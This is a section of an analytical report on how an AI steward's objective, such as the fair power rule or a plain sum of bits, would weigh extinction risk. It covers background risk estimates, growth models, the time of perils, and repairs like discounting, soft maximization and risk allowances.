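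Suppose an AI carries a one-off extinction risk of 10%, and research halves that risk every 2.9 months. To minimize total risk, a steward should wait about 33 months if the background risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, or about 14 months if it is 1% a year. (These are original calculations, and they optimistically assume that research never gets harder.) When research works this well, the wait should be only somewhat shorter even in a very dangerous world. But if research doesn't reduce the AI's risk at all, waiting just adds background risk.

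### When does faster growth lower the total risk?

In Jones's models, as in much of the economic work on this subject, a world that stops developing is perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that this assumption is wrong if any risky technology already exists. They conclude that the rate of technological growth with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer.

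The 2024 version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner builds the argument up from a very simple model. The yearly risk, δ, depends only on the level of technology, A, which keeps rising. The total risk over all time is

$$X = \int \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot{A}}\, dA$$

where Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances when it is at level A. One divided by that speed is the time humanity spends near that level. The probability of never suffering an existential catastrophe is e⁻ˣ. Going faster leaves less time at each level, so X falls.

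To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose humanity has to pass through a stage that lasts 200 years at the present pace of technological progress and carries a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and that everything afterwards is safe. The total risk is about 18%. At double the pace, the stage lasts 100 years and the total risk is about 9.5%. If technology stopped for good halfway through, the 0.1% risk would recur every year and extinction would eventually become certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might drop, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the rest of the century again.

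If better technology never brings the yearly risk down towards zero, X is infinite and a catastrophe is inevitable however fast technology advances. So in this model, a lasting acceleration of technology as a whole either helps or makes no difference.

That gives no reason to expect the risk to fall. The second model does, because in it a planner can give up some consumption to reduce the yearly risk. Poor societies spend little on safety because they need the consumption. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. The risk rises and then falls, even if every new technology is more dangerous than the last. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have found it in models of pollution.

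The yearly risk falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of lasting indefinitely only if the coefficient of risk aversion is above 1. At exactly 1, which is logarithmic utility, the yearly risk falls in inverse proportion to the time that has passed, which is just too slow for the total to stay finite. A steward that adds up bits has logarithmic utility in options. If it were the planner in this model, it would keep putting resources into options when it should put them into safety, and extinction would eventually come. The fair power rule follows the same curve as a coefficient of 2, so it would leave some chance of lasting survival. (This comparison is original.) That chance is a point in favour of scores with a maximum, which looked merely timid in the case of the devil's deals.

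Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with a coefficient of 1.5, growth of 2% a year and a present risk of 0.1% a year, a figure they take from the economist Nicholas Stern. The risk peaks in about 25 years, and the probability that humanity never suffers a catastrophe is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that probability by 0.7 percentage points. By this report's own calculation from their figures, a steward interested only in survival would accept a one-off risk of up to about 1.1% for such a jump.

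The results are weaker for transition risk. If each new technology poses the same risk whenever people develop it, speed doesn't change the total risk, and never developing the technology is safest. If developing several technologies at once is more dangerous than developing them in sequence, going faster adds risk unless it also prompts people to take more precautions. In the model it often does, because one precaution can cover many experiments at once. Monitoring waste water for new diseases works this way, but safety equipment in individual laboratories does not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their formula exaggerates the effect.

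The business newsletter 2PM, in *Strategy* (2026), quotes a passage from the rewritten paper which adds that the safest growth rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. 2PM concludes that people escape risk by outrunning it. That goes well beyond the paper, because a positive growth rate can still be slower than today's and the argument depends on two assumptions that may not hold.

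This argument assumes that everything relevant to safety speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology accelerates while protective measures improve on their own timetable, and the chance of lasting survival falls from above zero to zero. A steward will usually be deciding on particular projects, not the speed of all technology, and bringing vaccines forward is very different from bringing engineered pathogens forward. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) similarly argues that if transformative AI could arrive soon, steering research in a safer direction for even several years could be quite valuable.

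The argument also assumes that governments buy about the right amount of safety. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, doubts this in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Companies and states keep most of the profit and power that dangerous capabilities bring, while the benefits of protection go to everybody, including rivals and people not yet born, so each government can hope that another will pay. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting failure of this kind could overturn their result. They also say their result is no argument against strict regulation, since growth lowers risk in their model partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

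### Will the danger ever pass?

Many people who worry about extinction believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high but will soon fall for good. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that they need this belief more than they realize, because if the risk stayed high, humanity would have only a short future to protect.

The belief matters far more to some of the steward's decisions than to others. A risk of 1 in 6 this century might continue at that rate forever, giving humanity about 550 more years on average, or it might vanish in 2126, leaving a million-year future. The table gives break-even risks for a steward that adds up bits without discounting (original calculations).

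| What happens after this century | Removing all of this century's risk | Doubling options ten years before a safe version arrives |
|---|---|---|
| The risk continues | 15% | 1 in 1,700 |
| The risk vanishes | 17% | 4 in 10 million |

The steward would accept about the same risk for a safe century in either case. In the first case, success adds only 100 years to an expected 550, but failure loses only those 550. The second column differs between the cases by a factor of about 1,500. A steward that expects the perils to end has a vast future to protect, so it will risk hardly anything on projects that do nothing for safety. It will risk more on them if it thinks the perils will never end, because it then has much less to lose.

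Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis has little support. It requires the yearly risk, which has recently risen, to fall almost to zero and stay there for longer than civilization has existed, and few quantities behave like that. If the risk fell only from 1 in 550 to 1 in 10,000, humanity could expect another 10,000 years, a hundredth of the million years in the table.

The alternatives also have difficulties, though. A risk of 1 in 6 a century can't be the historical norm, because a species would have practically no chance of surviving it for 200,000 years. The risk must have risen recently, and it could fall again if its causes weaken. The online entry *Time of perils* quotes Carl Shulman, who expects the risk to approach zero within a few centuries, partly because he thinks wealth and technology will protect people from every natural disaster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer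 their Kuznets curve as an economic reason for the same view. Thorstad criticized the model in an earlier draft of their paper, and they believe the current version answers his criticism.

It answers part of it. The model shows how a time of perils could end without luck or a change in human nature, but the result follows from the assumptions that safety is always affordable and that somebody sensible is buying it. Whether either is true is much of what Thorstad and his opponents disagree about. A steward would do better to give both futures some probability, and then the long one dominates the second column. Even a 10% chance of a million-year future brings the break-even risk down to roughly 4 in a million. (This is again an original calculation.)

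### How large is the background risk?

The best evidence we have is about the risk of extinction from natural causes. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, which would be very unlikely if nature posed a large threat. From this alone, *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) concludes that the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. At the first rate, humanity would have had less than a one in a million chance of surviving this long, and at the second, about one in ten. Using a longer record lowers the likely limit to 1 in 870,000, the figure that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use.

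No such record exists for dangers that people have created. Thorstad cites two older estimates. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 6, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for extinction by the same year. In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* named nuclear war and the malicious use of AI as threats that could end humanity this century. It considered both unlikely, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026).

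The newest estimates of the risk from AI differ widely. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts see a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe related to AI by 2030, rising to 2% by 2050. It contrasts this with a 25% chance of extinction within a few decades, which it attributes to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano then said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

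Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that the 10% has no data behind it and only sounds scientific. That is fair, but a steward still needs a number, because leaving the risk out of the calculation amounts to setting it at zero. Better forecasting may help a little. The Forecasting Research Institute now publishes risk estimates from a group of AI models that it says are approaching the accuracy of the best human forecasters. But nobody would survive to score a correct forecast of extinction, so the models' accuracy on ordinary questions is only indirect evidence here.

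To see what the spread does, imagine a project that would end the background risk for good, and suppose that a perfectly safe version will be ready in ten years. The steward should go ahead now only if the one-off risk is lower than the risk of extinction during those ten years. (The last column is original. It spreads each estimate evenly over its period and takes "a few decades" as 30 years.)

| Estimate | Highest one-off risk worth taking to avoid the wait |
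|---|---|
| Natural extinction, 1 in 870,000 a year | 1 in 87,000 |
| Experts on AI catastrophe, 2% by 2050 | 0.8% |
| Stern, 0.1% a year | 1% |
| Ord, 1 in 6 by 2100 | About 2% |
| Amodei, 25% within a few decades | 9% |
| Anthropic's head of alignment science, over 10% in ten years | Over 10% |

The figure in the experts' row is probably too high for this purpose, since a catastrophe wouldn't necessarily kill everyone. Even so, the answers in the first and last rows differ by a factor of nearly 10,000.

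All of this treats the estimates as background risk, which is right only if the danger will exist whatever the steward decides. But much of the danger from AI comes from systems that nobody has built yet. If the steward can stop people from building them, the estimates become the transition risk of going ahead. If an AI would permanently double everyone's options and do nothing else, a steward that adds up bits would break even at a risk of 3.2%. It would therefore approve the AI at the experts' 2% and refuse at 10% or 25%. A steward using the fair power rule would refuse at all three.

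*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the most advanced AI development. That makes sense if they think people can still avoid the danger by not building these systems. But if a rival will build them regardless, a veto removes little of the risk, and a 10% risk estimate becomes a reason to support a safer project quickly. The steward therefore needs to know who else would go ahead after a refusal, and it can't learn that from a forecast of the total danger.

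## Can constraints or discounting leave room for risk?

A designer who likes the fair power rule but not its one-in-a-billion ceiling could keep the formula and change how the steward uses it. The steward could keep the score above a minimum instead of maximizing it, or choose less strictly among its options. It could also discount the future, or count only people who are alive now. A designer who prefers the plain sum could add a penalty for extinction or set a limit on risk.

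(The calculations below are original unless the text credits them to a source. They use the standard example, with all three parameters of the fair power rule at 1, dead people's places kept at 0 bits and no danger from refusing, except where other assumptions appear.)

### A floor instead of a target

Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI system could use aggregate power as a constraint while it pursues some other aim, such as helping a particular person whose wishes it learns by working with them. In one version, an action is permissible only if humanity's expected long-run power afterwards is at least today's level. With ρ = 1, and written in terms of penalties, the condition is

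$$\mathbb{E}\,2^{-L(s')} \le \frac{2^{-\eta P(s)}}{1-\gamma}$$

Here s is the present state of the world and s′ is the state after the action. The left side is the expected discounted total of all future penalties. The right side is what that total would be if today's penalty continued forever.

In the standard example, the condition permits the project if its extinction risk is at most 1 in 2.1 billion. A steward that maximizes the same score has the same break-even risk and the same risk ceiling. Under the condition, the steward no longer has to pursue power for its own sake, but death counts as heavily as before.

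The condition can also forbid every action, including doing nothing. Suppose the background risk is 1 in 10,000 a year and the steward discounts by 1% a year. The expected penalty from doing nothing is then about ten million times the permitted level, and no number of extra options could offset the excess. The steward would have a permissible action only if it could bring the background risk below about 1 in 100 billion a year. Heitzig and Potham warn that a constraint of this kind might make the problem infeasible.

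The designer would then have to decide what the steward does when no action is permissible. If it takes the action that comes closest to meeting the condition, it is maximizing the fair power score again. The designer could instead replace today's level with the level expected after a refusal. The steward could then always refuse, but the limit for the standard project would still be 1 in 2.1 billion.

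A floor on total bits leaves more room for risk. With the same background risk and discount, the steward could accept the standard project at a risk of up to 2.3%. But it could not refuse every project, because people could then expect an average of only 29.7 bits each over time.

Setting the floor at today's level also lets the steward offset extinction risk with progress that would have happened anyway. If everyone's options were about to double safely, a floor on total bits would permit a 3.2% risk of extinction for a project that added nothing to anybody's options. The steward might take that risk just because the person it was helping wanted the project.

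### Soft maximization

The AI system in Heitzig and Potham's theory doesn't always take the action with the best score. It chooses at random, with better actions more likely, which they call soft maximization. The parameter β sets how strongly the system favours better actions. At zero it chooses blindly, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best. If the steward can only go ahead or refuse, the odds of going ahead are

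$$\frac{\Pr(\text{go ahead})}{\Pr(\text{refuse})} = \left(\frac{\text{expected penalty after refusing}}{\text{expected penalty after going ahead}}\right)^{\beta}$$

In their gridworld experiment, Heitzig and Potham set β to 5 to avoid over-optimization. With that setting and a 1% risk of extinction, the odds that the steward goes ahead with the standard project are about 7 × 10⁻³⁶, so in practice it would always refuse.

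Lowering β makes the steward more willing to go ahead, but for the wrong reason. The table gives the probability that it goes ahead with each of three projects.

| β | Doubles everyone's options, no risk | Doubles everyone's options, 1% extinction risk | Kills everyone for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97% | 7 × 10⁻³⁶ | 7 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 1 | 67% | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.1 | 52% | 17% | 11% |

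With β at 0.1, the steward accepts the project with a 1% extinction risk about one time in six, but it also accepts the project that makes extinction certain one time in nine. Under the fair power rule, the two projects' scores are much closer to each other than to the score for refusing, so a steward random enough to accept one will often accept the other.

Repeated offers make this worse, because the steward can reconsider a refusal but can't undo extinction. If each offer is a separate choice, a steward with β = 0.1 has about an even chance of choosing certain extinction by the sixth offer.

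Heitzig and Potham use soft maximization for a different purpose, to provide some protection against actions that only seem empowering because the model is wrong or the measure misses something important. This protection is slight for a single yes-or-no decision. If the model wrongly assigns zero risk to a fatal project and predicts that it will double everyone's options, a steward with β = 5 still goes ahead 97% of the time.

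### Discounting the future

The fair power rule already includes some discounting, since one of its axioms requires the score to rise when power moves to an earlier moment. In the gridworld experiment, each step counted 99% as much as the one before. That discount is mild for a robot fetching a key, but if a steward made one decision a day with the same setting, a day one year from now would count only 2.6% as much as today.

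Discounting doesn't change the break-even risk for the standard project, but it raises that risk when refusing a project only delays the gain. For a ten-year delay, a 1% discount raises the break-even risk to 0.3% under the plain sum, but only to about 1 in 22 billion under the fair power rule.

The steward also accepts more danger when the gain comes early and the danger comes late, and it can accept far too much. Suppose a project doubles everyone's options today but is certain to kill everyone on a known future date. The table shows how far off that date must be for the steward to accept the project.

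| Yearly discount rate | Plain sum | Fair power rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 345 years | 2,160 years |
| 5% | 70 years | 440 years |
| 33% | 12 years | 75 years |

The two higher rates come from *The Paradox of Doom*, which reports that models of whole economies typically use about 5% and cites a meta-analysis that found an average of about 33% in experiments with individuals. A steward that used the 33% rate would accept human extinction a little over 12 years from now in return for one extra bit for each person now. At that rate, even the fair power rule, which refuses a two-in-a-billion risk of extinction today, would permit certain extinction within a lifetime.

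Discounting also weakens the motive to make the world safer. In the earlier example, halving the background risk was worth a one-off risk of 50% without discounting, but only 0.5% with a 1% discount. *The Paradox of Doom* describes a related problem that arises even if the planner has no preference for the present as such. With a stable population, extinction risk is itself a reason to discount, because the future may never come. The greater the danger people believe they are in, the less they expect to gain by investing in the future, including in safety. The paper makes an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk.

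How much that exception helps depends on what share of the danger a measure removes. With no other discounting, a project that lowers the background risk from 2 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 10,000 is worth a one-off risk of up to 50%. If the background risk starts at 1% a year, the same reduction of 1 in 10,000 is worth a one-off risk of only up to 1%, because something else will probably kill everyone fairly soon anyway. A project that removed the whole danger would be worth almost any one-off risk in either case. The paradox therefore applies mainly to partial measures, which are probably the only kind available.

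For a steward that cares only about people now alive, discounting can have the opposite effect. Bostrom points out that much of what these people could gain from superintelligence is extra years in the distant future, and a discount reduces the value of those years. With a 3% discount, the 97% cut-off from his simplest comparison falls to about 44%. (The 44% is this report's own calculation, based on his death rates before and after a successful launch.) Bostrom adds that if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, impatience becomes a reason to launch sooner.

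### Counting only people now alive

The lifetime version of the fair power rule, from an appendix by Heitzig and Potham, adds up each person's years before it combines people:

$$L_h = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left(\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma_h^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta I_h(s_u)}\right)^{\rho}, \qquad L' = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi L_h}$$

The discount factor γₕ can differ from person to person, and Heitzig and Potham suggest that life expectancy could inform it. When all three parameters are 1, changing the order makes no difference by itself, because adding up penalties by person and by year gives the same total in either order. But the list of people can make a difference, for example if the steward lists only the individuals now alive, each of whom will die some day, instead of the 8 billion places used so far.

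Take a person with 40 years left and a discount factor of 0.975, and count every year after death at 0 bits. The penalty for the 40 living years is negligible, so nearly all of the person's total comes from being dead afterwards. On a scale where dying today scores 1, dying in 40 years scores 0.975⁴⁰, or 0.363. Ten more years of life would lower that to 0.282. The break-even risk for a project that gives everybody those ten years is

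$$p^* = \frac{0.363 - 0.282}{1 - 0.282} \approx 11\%$$

Doubling everyone's options without lengthening their lives still justifies a risk of only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. This version lets the steward take some risk for a project that postpones death, but almost none for one that only adds options. The 11% would be 6% with a discount factor of 0.95, 16% with 0.99 and 20% with no discounting.

With the factor at 0.975, even endless life would still justify a risk of at most 36%, and this ceiling falls the longer people have left to live. It would be 8% if everybody had 100 years left, and 0.6% with 200 years left. That seems sensible, since people with long lives ahead have more to lose and more time to wait. Bostrom similarly writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence, when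 it would be safer and most of them would still be alive.

People of different ages would disagree widely about how much risk this steward should take. In exchange for ten extra years of life, a person with five years left would break even at a 62% risk of immediate death, while a person with 70 years left would break even at about 4%.

More seriously, future generations are given no weight. If a treatment gave everyone ten more years but left them all unable to have children, the steward would approve it, and humanity would end when the last patient died. A steward that updated its list every year would also keep revising its judgments, because each new baby would add a lifetime that the previous calculation had ignored.

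*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* also finds a case for taking risks when deciding when to deploy advanced AI. In its model, risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. The author notes the worrying consequence that spreading AI safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk.

Not everyone on the steward's list would welcome its help. In *Full speed ahead*, a response to Bostrom's paper, Haggstrom calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. A steward that cared only about people now alive would at least have to ask them what risks they accept, though one objector doesn't refute a calculation about averages.

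### A price on extinction

If the fair power rule is too strict and the plain sum too lax, the designer could use the plain sum and subtract a fixed penalty when humanity dies out. With a penalty of X bits for each person now alive, the break-even risk for the standard project is 1/(31 + X). That is 0.1% with a penalty of 969 bits and one in a million with about a million bits. The designer can get any break-even risk below 3.2% by choosing X, but must first decide what that risk should be.

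The penalty doesn't cap the risk either. With a penalty of 969 bits, the steward would still accept a 97% risk of extinction to multiply the population by a thousand at 30 bits per person.

The same adjustment works badly with the fair power rule, where the designer would have to make death count for less. To raise the break-even risk for the standard project to 1%, the designer would have to count each dead person at about 24.3 bits, as if they had 21 million options. Anyone alive with fewer options than that could then raise the score by dying. That would defeat the purpose of choosing this rule, which was to protect the least powerful people.

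Climate economists have also found that their results depend on a chosen number. Weitzman (2009), in *On modeling and interpreting the economics of catastrophic climate change*, considered disasters whose probability falls so slowly as they get worse that the expected loss may not be finite unless someone limits how bad the worst outcome can be. That limit works like a value for human life on Earth, and the result depends heavily on it. Weitzman wrote of an "economic inability to evaluate meaningfully the catastrophic losses" from disastrous warming. Extinction is a definite event with a definite number of deaths, but those facts don't determine how many bits to subtract for it.

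### A fixed allowance of risk

Perhaps the designer should choose the acceptable risk directly. The steward could maximize total bits but reject any project with an extinction risk above, say, 1 in 10,000. This limit is easy to explain, and unlike a penalty, it can't be outweighed by an enormous gain in bits.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, describes a problem with limits like this. He considers moral theories in which one kind of reason outweighs any amount of some lesser good, and asks what they imply when nobody is certain that the weightier reason applies. If any chance that it applies is enough, the theory forbids almost everything, and if only certainty is enough, it forbids almost nothing. With a threshold in between, two actions can each be permissible, whether or not the other takes place, even though doing both is forbidden.

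For the steward, this means somebody can get around the limit by dividing a project into parts. A project with a 1% risk of extinction is far over the limit, but if it is split into 101 stages, each with a risk slightly below 1 in 10,000, every stage passes. This can happen without anyone cheating, because large projects come in stages anyway and there is often no fact about where one project ends and the next begins.

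Limiting the total risk across all projects would be too restrictive. Huemer's example is a court that may not knowingly punish the innocent. Even if it convicts people only when their chance of being innocent is less than a thousandth of the permitted risk, it will almost certainly exceed the limit over millions of trials, so a cap on the total would rule out nearly any justice system. A steward with a total allowance of 1% would likewise use it up eventually and then have to refuse every risky project forever, however small the risk and however large the benefit. Renewing the allowance every century avoids that, but if the steward uses all of it each time, humanity has only an even chance of lasting 6,900 years.

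Someone also has to decide which risks count toward the allowance. If all of them do, a background risk of 1 in 10,000 a year uses up a 1% allowance in about a century, even if the steward does nothing. If only risks from the steward's own projects count, ten stewards with 1% each could together run a risk of nearly 10%. That narrower allowance could also rule out a project that reduces the total risk. Suppose the background risk is 1 in 1,000 a year, which amounts to a 9.5% chance of extinction over the next century. The steward would have to refuse a project that eliminated this risk but carried a one-off 2% risk of its own.

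Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, defend thresholds by applying them to each individual separately. On this view, a court that convicts two people who are each very probably guilty wrongs neither, even if the chance that at least one is innocent exceeds the threshold. This defence has some force when different people bear different risks. But extinction threatens the same people every time, so each person's risk adds up just as the total does.

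Limits on the risk to each innocent person also ignore how many people die together. In one of Huemer's examples, a soldier can end a war by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or by firing a nuclear missile at one of ten cities chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. A 10% limit forbids shooting the man but permits firing the missile, because each inhabitant's risk is only 10%.

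Huemer concludes that the simplest solution is to give the weightier reason a large but finite weight and multiply it by the probability. In the steward's case, this brings back the penalty for extinction. The steward then gains almost nothing by dividing a project into small steps, because the expected penalties add up to nearly the same amount. But the steward will again accept nearly any risk if the benefit is large enough. A designer could address both problems by combining a penalty with a limit on total risk, but would then have to justify two numbers instead of one.

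### How the repairs compare

| Repair | Does it end freezing? | Projects it helps | New fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expected fall in power, under the fair power rule | No | None in the standard example | Background risk can leave no permissible action |
| Soft maximization with β = 5 | No | Only those close to break-even | The steward may eventually accept a bad project if the offer keeps coming back |
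| Discounting | In part | Those with early gains and late dangers, or whose gains would otherwise only come later | Permits certain extinction if it is far enough away, and weakens the motive for lasting safety |
| Counting only people now alive, in the lifetime version | In part | Those that lengthen life | Ignores future generations |
| Finite penalty for extinction, with the plain sum | Yes, if the penalty is moderate | Those with large enough gains | The chosen number decides the answer, and there is still no risk ceiling |
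| Risk allowance, with the plain sum | Yes, up to the limit | Those with risks below the limit | Small steps evade a limit on each project, and a limit on total risk runs out |
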